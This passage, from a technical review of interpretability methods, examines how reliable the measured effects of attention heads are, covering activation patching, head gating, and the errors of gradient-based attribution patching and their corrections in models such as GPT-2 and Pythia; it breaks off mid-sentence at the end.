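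Another way to compare the models is by the number of documents needed for the signal variance to equal the noise variance, which happens at a reliability of 0.5. If $n$ documents give a reliability of $r$, that number is $n(1-r)/r$. It is about 17 for GPT-2, 89 for Pythia-160M, 57 for Pythia-410M, 16 for Pythia-1.4B and 19 for Pythia-2.8B. A reliability of 0.9 takes nine times as many documents, or roughly 150 for GPT-2 and 800 for Pythia-160M. The two largest Pythia models here need about as many documents as GPT-2. Basavaraj and Kumar do not claim a trend with model size, because the values do not rise steadily and the larger models received fewer documents.

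The cosine between a head's output and its own value vector was much more stable than the effect of removing the output's component along that vector. On the same documents, the cosine's split-half correlation was at least 0.967 in all five models, so the documents were adequate for describing what the heads compute. The noise enters later, in how much a change to a head's output affects the model's prediction of the text.

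Basavaraj and Kumar classify an effect as "reliable" if its split-half correlation is at least 0.6, "attenuated" between 0.3 and 0.6, and "unresolvable" below 0.3. The categories are meant to keep researchers from misinterpreting a weak correlation between head effects and some other property of the heads. If the effects are unresolvable, a weak correlation is no evidence that the two are unrelated, because the effects may be mostly noise.

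The cut-offs are conventions that Basavaraj and Kumar state without deriving. At 0.3, the noise variance in one half of the data is 2.3 times the signal variance, and at 0.6 it is two-thirds of the signal variance. Because the cut-offs apply to half the data, the corresponding reliabilities for the full sample are higher, about 0.46 and 0.75. Noise would therefore still account for a quarter of the full-sample variance of an effect that only just counts as reliable.

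The category also depends on the amount of data. By the Spearman–Brown formula, Pythia-160M would move from attenuated to reliable with about 133 documents per half, and Pythia-410M with about 85. With 64 documents, the uncertainty range for Pythia-160M extends below 0.3, so a different sample of documents might have put it in the lowest category. Each label applies to an experiment of a particular size, and a researcher planning a different size would need to rescale the correlation first.

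### New prompts: searching for a set of heads

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) repeats a search for important heads in Pythia-410M instead of measuring every head's effect. Each prompt has 200 Bs and Cs in total, followed by 50 As and a fixed cue. The measured output is the difference between the model's logits for two arbitrary words, "various" and "successful". Raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifts this difference, and the goal of the search is to find a small set of heads that accounts for the shift.

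The search narrows all 384 heads to a pool of 48, then builds a set of up to 12 by repeatedly adding the head that most improves a combined score. Half of the score measures how much of the shift disappears when the experimenter zeroes the set's outputs at the last position. The other half measures how well the shift returns when the experimenter replaces those outputs with their averages from prompts with the other count.

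Li and colleagues ran the search with five random seeds (numbers that start a program's random choices) for each of four ways to order the letters. In three of the orderings, all five runs gave identical sets. But these orderings fix the position of every letter, so all five runs used the same two prompts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement does not show whether the sets would stay the same with new prompts.

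Only the fourth ordering, which shuffles the letters, gives each seed new prompts. The paper lists the sets for three of its five seeds, with eight, seven and six heads. Five heads (10.2, 14.7, 15.10, 17.3 and 19.14) appear in all three sets, two others appear in two, and another two appear in only one. The Jaccard overlap (heads in both sets divided by heads in either) is 6/9, 5/9 and 6/7 for the three pairs of seeds. Two random sets of seven from a pool of 48 would share about one head, an overlap of roughly 0.08, so the agreement between seeds is clearly not due to chance.

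These overlaps are not reliabilities, and there is no simple way to convert them. A search that adds one head at a time may leave out a useful head because it has already picked another with the same function. Each head is also either in the set or out of it, so a tiny change in a score can add or remove one. When Li and colleagues kept the candidate pool and changed only the relative weight of the two halves of the score, to 25:75 or 75:25, the average overlap with the original sets was 0.82 to 0.89.

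The set of selected heads varied more across the five seeds than its combined effect did. Zeroing the selected heads removed 86.6% of the shift on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, so different sets can evidently have almost the same effect.

A theorem in the same paper covers the first step of the search, which shortlists heads by how far their outputs point towards one answer word over the other, without intervening on them. With 384 heads and 48 independent pairs of prompts, the theorem guarantees the correct shortlist with 95% probability only if the last head on the list and the first head off it differ by more than about 1.3 standard deviations of the pair-to-pair variation. Few adjacent heads in a ranking of 384 are likely to differ by that much, but the bound is a worst case and the ranking will often be right with a smaller gap.

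### New donors: activation patching of whole heads

Mazaheri's experiment is the clearest published case of exact, whole-head activation patching repeated with new donor prompts. The model was Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, and the task was to track objects as they change places. For each of 140 prompts, Mazaheri copied activations from another prompt, the donor, and measured how far this moved the donor's value up the model's vocabulary ranking. Mazaheri computed the ranking three to five layers above the patch, using a linear map from intermediate layers to output tokens. The experiment used four pairings, each of which kept the same 140 prompts but gave every prompt a different donor.

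Of the 42 components, 14 were significant in all four pairings. Each pairing alone had 15 to 23 significant components, or 7% to 64% more. Most of the unstable components were individual heads in layer 39 with very small effects, and Mazaheri's results for four heads in that layer show how much the estimates varied.

| Head in layer 39 | Pairing 1 | Pairing 2 | Pairing 3 | Pairing 4 | Significant in |
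|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0130 | 0.0121 | 0.0105 | 0.0116 | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | −0.0148 | −0.0149 | −0.0136 | −0.0117 | 4 of 4 |
| 15 | 0.0090 | 0.0079 | 0.0058 | 0.0094 | 4 of 4 |
| 17 | 0.0028 | 0.0020 | 0.0012 | 0.0036 | 2 of 4 |

For each of these heads, the standard deviation across pairings is between 0.0010 and 0.0016. Head 17 was no noisier than the others, but it was unstable because its average effect, 0.0024, is only about twice its standard deviation. For head 5, the average effect is about nine times the standard deviation. Even so, head 17 had a positive effect in every pairing, and its estimate never came near those of heads 0 and 5.

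A set of effects can therefore be quite reliable while the list of significant heads keeps changing. Layer 39 has 24 heads. If the 20 heads missing from the table had zero effect and the same donor noise as these four, the reliability of one pairing would be about 0.9. This figure is only an illustration, since the table shows selected heads, and it is likely too high because all four pairings used the same 140 prompts.

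Mazaheri also repeated a patch of the whole residual stream on a different task, in which the model identifies the language of a passage, and counted how often the model's output switched to the answer that the donor implied. At layer 45, the excess rate of switches was 0.227, 0.330 and 0.337 in three pairings. The highest rate was at layer 39, 42 or 45 depending on the pairing, and Mazaheri declined to name a peak. The broad pattern was much more stable, with no detectable effect up to layer 33 and a clear one from layer 39 in every pairing.

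The head effects in the table are effects on an intermediate reading, not on the model's answers, and on the language task the two differed. Patching the residual stream at layer 39, the layer's whole attention output, or head 15 alone moved the intermediate reading by nearly the same amount. But the residual-stream patch changed the answer to the predicted one in 29 of 80 cases, the attention patch in one, and the head 15 patch in none. On a continuous measure, the attention patch still moved the model towards the donor's answer, about a seventh as far as the residual-stream patch did. Stable head effects on an intermediate reading are therefore a poor guide to how much those heads affect the output.

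### The missing value for whole-head and path patching

The closest result for path patching comes from *HydraHead*, where Tan and colleagues used patching to decide which of a model's heads to convert to a more efficient form of attention. They tested Qwen3-1.7B, which has 448 query heads, on retrieving a number or code from a long text. Each donor prompt replaced the correct answer with a random alternative of the same type and length. They first measured each head's direct effect by patching it while freezing the downstream attention outputs. They then used path patching to find earlier heads that act through the heads with large direct effects. A head's importance depends on the larger of its two effects.

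Tan and colleagues then checked how many samples this ranking needs. The ranking from six samples had a rank correlation of about 0.921 with the ranking from 32 samples, and the correlation levelled off by 12 samples. They conclude that the ranking is stable from roughly six samples, and that the set of top heads is more stable than the ranks of individual heads.

A correlation of 0.921 with a larger sample is different from a split-half correlation of 0.921. If the six samples are among the 32, both rankings contain some of the same errors. Under the additive noise model, with signal variance $\tau^2$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$ for one sample, the expected correlation between the average of $k$ samples and the average of all $N$ is

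$$r_{k,N} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/N}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/k}}.$$

With no signal, this equals $\sqrt{k/N}$, which is 0.43 for six samples out of 32 and 0.61 for 12. It reaches 1 when $k$ equals $N$, however noisy the data are. A rising curve that flattens near 1 is therefore weaker evidence of stability than it looks.

Still, 0.921 is far above 0.43. Solving the equation gives a reliability of about 0.81 for the six-sample scores, or 0.87 if the six samples are separate from the 32. These are not reliability values for either activation patching or path patching, because the importance score combines the two methods and the calculation treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one. They do suggest that a few samples can give fairly reliable scores on this task, where every prompt has the same structure and requires the same kind of retrieval.

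Tan and colleagues could have obtained the missing value from their own data by ranking the heads on two separate sets of 16 samples for each type of patching. Mazaheri's data come close to providing it, since the effects of all 24 heads in layer 39 under four pairings would give an intraclass correlation, but only for the choice of donor. Mazaheri does compare separate sets of prompts for the residual stream. At layer 39, the excess rate of switched answers was 0.400 on the 25 prompts used to choose the layer and the head, and 0.364 on 55 others. The screening that picked out head 15 has no equivalent comparison because it used only the same 25 prompts.

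### New optimisation seeds: learning which heads to switch off

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) intervene on all heads at once. They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and adjust all the gates together so that the model predicts the right text as well as possible, while keeping the model's weights fixed. Many heads make no difference to a task, so their gates could take any value. To identify these heads, they fit the gates twice, with a slight pressure towards 1 the first time and towards 0 the second. A head whose gate stays high despite the pressure towards 0 counts as facilitating the task.

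They repeated the procedure with ten random seeds on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5, given as a range across the four models.

| Task | High score in all ten runs | High score in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

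The gap between the columns comes partly from using ten runs, since more runs give each head more chances both to score high once and to fail once. On the syntax task, an average of 25.6% of heads scored high in each run. If these were the same heads every time, both columns would show about 26%. If every head had the same 25.6% chance in each run, about 95% would score high at least once and practically none would do so every time. Averaged over the four models, 70% of heads actually scored high at least once and 1.2% did so every time.

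These percentages give a rough estimate of reliability if we assume that each head has its own probability of scoring high, that these probabilities follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and that 25.6% is the share scoring high in a typical syntax run. Both syntax figures then fit a correlation of about 0.3 between the high-or-low results of two runs. The same calculation gives about 0.6 for mathematics, where the overall share was 52.6%. Averaging ten runs would raise these values to about 0.8 and 0.94, so a single run is a poor guide to which heads matter for syntax, but ten runs together are fairly informative.

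Nam and colleagues also report much higher correlations (minimum 94.92%, average 99.2%), but these compare scores between different models and do not measure whether a head receives the same score with a new seed.

The disagreement between seeds and the noise in a patching experiment have different sources. Nam and colleagues suggest that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that each optimisation run finds one of them. A head's gate then depends on which other heads that run kept. Patching involves no such search, because it changes one head while the rest of the model runs as usual. Low agreement between gating runs is therefore no reason to expect patching to be unreliable, but it does support the idea that heads can replace one another, which affects what a patching result means.

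Nam and colleagues compared their scores with heads that other researchers had identified by patching, using each head's highest score from 10 or 20 runs. By that measure, the heads identified by patching scored much higher than the rest. Using the maximum is reasonable for testing whether a head belongs to any sufficient set, but it doesn't show how often the head failed to appear.

### Why the values differ

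Data quantity is the best-supported explanation for some of the differences, since averaging over more independent inputs reduces noise. Tan and colleagues observed the expected improvement within one model, although overlap between their samples may account for part of it. Data quantity cannot explain the gap between GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, because Basavaraj and Kumar used 64 documents per half for both models.

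Mazaheri's data show that effect size matters for the stability of significance tests on individual heads, but we don't know whether it also explains the difference between models. Pythia-160M's heads may have more similar effects than GPT-2's, or their effects may vary more from document to document. A correlation of 0.419 is compatible with either explanation. Basavaraj and Kumar have published their results for every head, so anyone could test these explanations by estimating the signal and noise variances for each model.

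In GPT-2 small, zero ablation of whole heads gave a rank correlation of 0.974 between two sets of templated prompts, against 0.795 for removing one direction on ordinary text. Templates may explain the higher value, because they make every prompt exercise the same behaviour, whereas in ordinary text a head may matter for only a few words in a few documents. This is plausible but remains a conjecture, because the two experiments also differ in the intervention and the metric. A fair test would apply both interventions to both kinds of text in the same model. Uniform prompts also do not guarantee stable results, since the selected heads changed even across Li and colleagues' shuffled prompts, which differ only in the order of their letters.

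Mazaheri tested the role of the metric by scoring the same patches in three ways: by the percentile rank used for the results above, by the logarithm of that rank, and by comparing the concept's log-probability with those of similarly common words. Under these scores, 14, 13 and 18 components respectively were significant in all four pairings. The third score also gave more significant components in each pairing, so the stable share was similar for all three, at 72%, 66% and 71% of the average count. In this experiment, the metric changed how many components were significant but had little influence on how consistent they were across pairings. None of these studies compares language-modelling loss with logit difference in the same way, so we can only guess how that choice affects reliability.

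Numerical precision also differs, and nobody has isolated its effect. Basavaraj and Kumar ran the two largest Pythia models in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, and Tan and colleagues used a different 16-bit format. Rounding could obscure very small effects. If it did in the larger Pythia models, their reliability at full precision would be higher than the values in the table.

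## How gradient approximations estimate a head's effect, and where they err

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced a way to estimate every head's effect on a prompt pair from three passes through the model, instead of one patched run per head. The estimates are often good, but they have systematic errors that using more prompts does not remove.

### One gradient for every head

Let $a$ be a head's activation on the prompt under study, $a+\delta$ its value on the donor prompt, and $M(a)$ the metric as a function of this one activation, with the rest of the input fixed. Exact patching measures $\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$. In the noising direction, this is the effect $d_h$ defined earlier with its sign reversed. If $M$ is smooth, a Taylor expansion gives

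$$\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

The gradient $\nabla M(a)$ lists how fast the metric changes with each element of the activation. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes, and $\Phi$ is the remainder. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

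Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every activation in a single backward pass. The method needs one forward pass on each of the two prompts to get $\delta$ for every head, and one backward pass from the metric. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is roughly equivalent to four forward passes per prompt pair, however many heads the model has.

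Exact patching of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes about 36 times as much compute as the gradient approximation, and patching GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads takes about 300 times as much. Nanda gives a ratio of 30,000 for GPT-2 XL because he assumes a separate patch for each head at each of 100 token positions.

Unlike exact effects, the estimates for all heads in one layer sum to the estimate for that layer's whole attention output. This doesn't hold across layers, because later activations depend on earlier ones.

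Nanda recommends the method for exploration, where a researcher ranks the components by gradient estimate and then patches the top ones exactly. A false positive then adds one unnecessary run, but an important head with a low estimate may never be patched. If a researcher instead uses all 144 estimates, for instance to correlate them with some other property of the heads, errors in any of them matter.

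### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the activation is a single number, the metric is $M(a)=e^a$, and the patch moves $a$ from 0 to 1. The exact effect is $e-1$, or 1.72. The slope at 0 is 1, so the gradient estimate is 1.00, which is 42% too low. A patch half as large has an exact effect of 0.65 and an estimate of 0.50, which is 23% too low. In this example, the relative error grows with the size of the patch. Nanda found the approximation decent for head outputs and bad for the residual stream, where a patch changes much more at once.

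Reversing the patch, from 1 to 0, gives an exact effect of −1.72, the same size as before. But the slope at 1 is 2.72, so the estimate is −2.72. Gradient estimates can therefore depend on which run supplies the gradient. Nanda takes it from the corrupted run, while Kramár and colleagues take it from the clean one.

Averaging over prompts does not remove this error. If half the prompts have $\delta=1$ and the other half have $\delta=-1$, the exact effects are 1.72 and −0.63, which average 0.54. The gradient estimates are 1 and −1, which average zero. The omitted second-order term depends on $\delta^2$, so it has the same sign on every prompt and does not cancel.

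### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues compared gradient estimates with exact patching in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated each head's query, key, value and output at each token position as a separate component. They found two common reasons why an important component gets an estimate near zero.

Saturated attention is one source of error in gradient approximations. A head computes its attention weights with a softmax, which turns the scores for the available positions into weights that sum to 1. When only one position's key changes, that position's weight is an S-shaped function of its score, and the curve is almost flat at both ends. Suppose the log-odds of attending to the position fall from 6 to −1. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.269, a drop of 0.73. Extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives a drop of only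 0.017, about 42 times too small.

To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and apply the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. Doing so for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The fix does not change the estimate for a head's output, since patching the output does not affect that head's own attention weights. The output can still feed the queries and keys of later heads with saturated attention, and the estimate still uses a linear approximation for those heads.

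The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Two of the worst-missed neurons in Pythia-12B had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, while the median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77.

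The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. In a 12-layer model where the component's whole indirect effect runs through one later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves the estimate at 0.01. These sum to 1.10, which GradDrop divides by 11 instead of 12 because the component's own layer contributes nothing. The result, 0.10, matches the true effect exactly only by chance, but the component no longer looks unimportant.

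AtP\* combines the two remedies. For attention components on a distribution of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend the softmax fix alone, because cancellation tends to be prompt-specific and averaging over prompts already reduces it.

These scores estimate a different quantity from the head effect $\theta_h$, because Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of the estimate on each prompt pair before averaging. A head that raises the metric by 0.5 on half the pairs and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest has a $\theta_h$ of zero but a score of 0.5. They evaluated only how well the methods find the largest effects, not how closely the estimated sizes match the exact ones.

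The AtP\* paper includes a statistical check because AtP\* can still miss components. The check draws random subsets of components and patches all the members of each subset at once, on randomly drawn prompt pairs. If effects add up, a component's effect can be estimated as the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't. Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances, then tests whether the component's effect could be as large as some threshold. The lowest threshold that the test can rule out for every component outside the top 1,024 is an upper confidence bound on the largest missed effect.

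The check takes little compute because each run gives information about every component, but it assumes that effects are roughly additive. If pairs of components interact, the estimate for each component is off by the sum of its interactions multiplied by the probability of including a component in a subset. Interactions are strong in the indirect-object circuit, where other heads take over when the name movers stop working. With only 144 heads, patching each one is simpler, so the check is more useful for thousands or millions of components.

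### Curvature in the later layers

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, start from the Taylor expansion above, where the error of attribution patching is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$ plus the remainder $\Phi$. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most $L_3$ along the path from $a$ to $a+\delta$, the remainder is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$, so the Hessian term should dominate for small patches.

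They mainly claim that the curvature comes from the network downstream of the patched component. Their evidence is from neurons in feed-forward layers, each of which applies its own nonlinear function. The curvature of that function had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the metric, which was 2 to 66 times larger. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than leaving them uncorrected.

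When Zhang and Wang patch a whole head, they replace its output after its attention has acted. That output enters the residual stream through a linear map, so all the curvature must come from later layers. This suggests that early heads are harder to approximate, because more layers come after them. In GPT-2 small, the median estimate of $L_3$ fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 208 heads, showed no such steady decline.

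The correction adds the missing term:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{HVP}} = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

The Hessian-vector product (HVP) correction doesn't require storing the full Hessian, which would be too big for thousands of activations. It needs only the product $H\delta$, which a second backward pass through $\nabla M\cdot\delta$ computes. In the exponential example, the correction raises the estimate from 1.00 to 1.50, against an exact value of 1.72. Splitting the patch into two steps and correcting each gives 1.66. With $K$ steps, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

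Across four models, the correction cut the median relative error for heads from 4–7% to 0.5–1.3%. Results were worse for the heads that matter most. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. In the Greater-Than task, the model has to give a year later than the one in the prompt, and in the factual task it has to complete a statement of fact.

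| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

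On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single quadratic step overshot and doubled the error. A quadratic step can also correct too little, as in the saturated-attention example, where it raises the predicted drop from 0.017 to 0.077 but the true drop is 0.73.

Curvature probably does not explain all the error in the table. Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between $a$ and $a+\delta$. As the number of points increases, this average multiplied by $\delta$ should approach the exact effect. Yet for Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. This lack of improvement suggests another source of error, such as numerical precision or a difference in how the two calculations apply the patch.

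The correction's cost depends on whether heads can share it. Zhang and Wang report 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components of Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 for plain attribution patching, and they describe computing one product for all components together. For head $i$, however, the joint product gives

$$\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j,$$

which includes the head's interactions with every other head as well as its own curvature term $\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\delta_i$. Isolating the head's own term takes a further backward pass for each head, while exact patching takes one forward pass. The five-step version, if it moves one head at a time, needs five forward and ten backward passes per head. For whole heads it is a good test of the theory but a poor substitute for simply patching the head.

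Zhang and Wang also compared their correction with AtP\* on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M. The error for heads was 4.4% with plain attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP\* and 1.0% with their correction. This is weak evidence against AtP\*, because they used their own implementation of it, and their description of GradDrop does not match the layer-by-layer procedure of Kramár and colleagues.

### A "reliability score" for single inputs

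Zhang and Wang define a score that they call reliability:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}.$$

The score is the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate, so it predicts the relative error for one head on one input. In the exponential example, the score is 0.5 and the actual error is 0.72 times the estimate.

The name of $\tilde{R}$ makes it easy to confuse with reliability in the sense of the share of variance across heads that is signal. $\tilde{R}$ doesn't use replicates or compare heads. If the estimates came from a handful of very different prompts, the vector of estimates could be mostly noise even though every head's $\tilde{R}$ was near zero.

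The score is a useful warning sign but produces many false alarms. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

One proposal is to compute the score for every component and correct only those above a threshold. But the numerator of the score is twice the size of the correction, so anyone who has the score can correct every head with no extra computation. The score makes more sense for choosing which heads to patch exactly.

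Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small shows why that step is worthwhile. Over 50 indirect-object prompts, its exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching gave 0.174 and ranked it 27th, and the second-order correction gave 0.404 and ranked it 12th. Its score of 1.32 was well above the threshold but understated the error, which was 3.4 times the attribution patching estimate.

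### Errors that recur across prompts

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2. A component with a large error on one set of prompts tended to have a similar error, with the same sign, on another. As in the exponential example, two samples of prompts can therefore agree closely on a wrong value.

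Errors that recur across prompts can also be predicted. Zhang and colleagues patched some heads exactly on a set of calibration prompts, averaged each head's error, and added that average to the head's mean gradient estimate on new prompts. On factual completion in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the error in the heads' estimated average effects by 75% to 79%, although only 13% to 18% of the heads were calibrated. Using the exact measurements alone to estimate the average effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to correct the gradient estimates.

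The correction can also increase the error, as it did by 52% on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B. The calibration measured heads on the prompts where their estimated effects were largest, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical of the head. Choosing each head's prompts at random would avoid that bias. The correction brought no clear gain on subject–verb agreement, and it did not clearly help identify the ten most important heads on any task.

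### Agreement with exact patching across heads

Zhang and Wang ranked all heads by average absolute effect, once with exact patching and once with attribution patching. They compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of head pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The last column converts this correlation to the share of pairs in the same order.

| Model | Heads | Task | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the same order |
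|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 384 | Indirect object | 0.35 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | Indirect object | 0.41 | 70% |
| GPT-2 small | 144 | Indirect object | 0.57 | 78% |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | Greater-Than | 0.58 | 79% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | Indirect object | 0.65 | 83% |
| GPT-2 small | 144 | Greater-Than | 0.69 | 84% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | Factual | 0.72 | 86% |

Zhang and Wang call this a strong global ranking. That seems generous for the lower values, since a random ranking would put half the pairs in the same order.

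The second-order correction changed none of these correlations by more than 0.015. Zhang and Wang say this is because it mainly helps heads near the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit. For example, it raised the overlap between the exact and approximate top 20 heads from 95% to 100% on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. But if the correction had removed most of the error for most heads, it should also have brought the full rankings closer together. It didn't, which is another hint that something besides curvature makes the exact and approximate scores differ.

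*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) made the same comparison in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads. The model had to continue abstract patterns, such as completing AAABAAA with B. The researchers scrambled the patterns, replaced each head's output at the final position with its average output from intact prompts, and measured the gain in the probability of the correct answer. Exact and approximate effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.60. The two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150.

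These results are closer to Zhang and Wang's than they look. If the scores had a joint normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.60 would correspond to a Kendall correlation of about 0.42, well inside Zhang and Wang's range. The Pearson correlation is so much higher because a few heads dominate it, as in the earlier example with 10 active heads. For example, if the effects have a standard deviation of 1 among 2% of the heads and 0.02 among the other 98%, the 2% account for 98% of the variance. If the approximation then correlates with the exact effects at 0.99 among the heads with large effects and at 0.62 among the rest, the overall Pearson correlation is 0.98 and the Spearman correlation is about 0.62.

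The high overlap of the top sets is consistent with this. When the important heads have much larger effects than the rest, moderate errors reorder them but rarely push one out of the set. Some of the disorder among the thousands of heads with tiny effects may come from the exact effects themselves, because for these heads they are differences between nearly equal probabilities and are sensitive to rounding.

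Pinier and colleagues conclude that attribution patching is good enough for selecting important heads, but that the complete rankings are not interchangeable. They describe the Pearson correlation as close agreement in effect magnitude, which slightly overstates the result, since a Pearson correlation doesn't change when the effects are rescaled. They also validated the method in only one model, then relied on it in 16 others.

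Agreement can be much worse on single prompts. Over 200 Greater-Than prompts in GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 70% of the five most important heads. On factual prompts it found 47% in Gemma-2-2B and 31% in Pythia-410M. These figures must be averages over prompts, because two lists of five can only overlap by a multiple of 20%. Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts has the highest Kendall correlation in the table, so averaging over prompts evidently hides a good deal of disagreement.

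Results from other kinds of model are mixed. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) found that the two methods mostly picked the same top heads in an image-and-text model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared effects layer by layer in two robot-control models. The Pearson and Spearman correlations were 0.946 and 0.972 in GR00T N1.7, but both were below 0.1 in π0.5. Whole layers are harder to approximate than single heads because the patches are larger. Still, the results differed so much between two models under the same test that there is reason to check a sample of heads with exact patching in every new model.

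### Cheaper path patching

Path patching takes more compute than activation patching because it measures pairs of components. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs made up of one head and another in a later layer. Counting the later head's query, key and value inputs separately gives 28,512 connections.

Nanda showed that the gradient method extends to these connections. A head's input is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so a change in the output of component $u$ enters the input of component $v$ unaltered. The score for the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

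$$(a_u' - a_u)\cdot\nabla_{v}M,$$

where $a_u$ and $a_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and donor prompts, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of $v$. The same three passes supply the scores for all edges. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) turned this into a circuit-finding method, edge attribution patching, which sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$. Zhang and Wang timed it at 1.6 seconds for 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

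An edge score covers only the direct connection between two heads, whereas Wang and colleagues' path patching also includes routes through the feed-forward layers in between. Those routes appear as separate edges. The score also treats the receiver and everything after it as linear, so it can miss an important connection when the receiver's attention is saturated.

The method fails completely if the gradient is zero. This happens with the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched output distribution has moved from the original. Without a patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient there is also zero and every edge scores zero. Using a logit difference instead avoids the problem.

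*Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a milder form of the same failure, in which the metric is nearly flat around the original prompt, so the gradient understates the effect of a larger change. A variant called EAP-IG addresses this by averaging gradients along a path from the original to the donor prompt. It took 4.9 seconds in Zhang and Wang's test. But EAP-IG changes all components together, so each score also reflects their interactions and no longer estimates the effect of changing one component alone.

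Researchers sometimes convert edge scores back to component scores. *Beyond Patching* does so by adding up the absolute scores of all edges attached to a component. This discards the signs, so a head whose edges have opposing effects can score high even if its total effect is close to zero. The sum measures a head's involvement and should not be used as an estimate of its effect.

Gradients may be unnecessary for estimating a head's direct effect on the output. Kramár and colleagues point out that researchers can find every component's direct effect with little compute by projecting its output directly onto the model's vocabulary. This method omits the response of later feed-forward layers, which Wang and colleagues include in the direct effect, and it doesn't measure the effects of heads that act only through other heads.

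Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, keep the exact measurement but apply it to fewer heads. They first use a fast pruning method to discard heads, scoring each one by its weights and by how much its activations differ between clean and corrupted prompts. They then add the heads kept by an older pruning method that ignores the contrast between prompts, and run ordinary path patching on the combined set. This shrank the search by 56% on average and cut computation by 60% to 93%.

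Pruning can discard heads that matter. In GPT-2 small, the contrastive method on its own kept 86% of the heads that full path patching had found while removing 68% of all heads. Andersen and colleagues' version of path patching also leaves out feed-forward layers as senders and receivers. Discarded heads get no estimate, so pruning produces a circuit and a partial list of effects. A researcher who needs an effect for all 144 heads must still use either the gradient approximation or the full set of patching runs.

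## What approximation does to the reliability figure

Gradient estimates contain errors that recur from one sample of prompts to the next. A recurring error looks the same as a lasting difference between heads, so it can raise the estimates' reliability while making them less accurate. An approximation can also lower reliability by weakening the signal more than the noise.

### Signal, fixed error and noise

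Write the approximate score for head $h$ from replicate $s$ as

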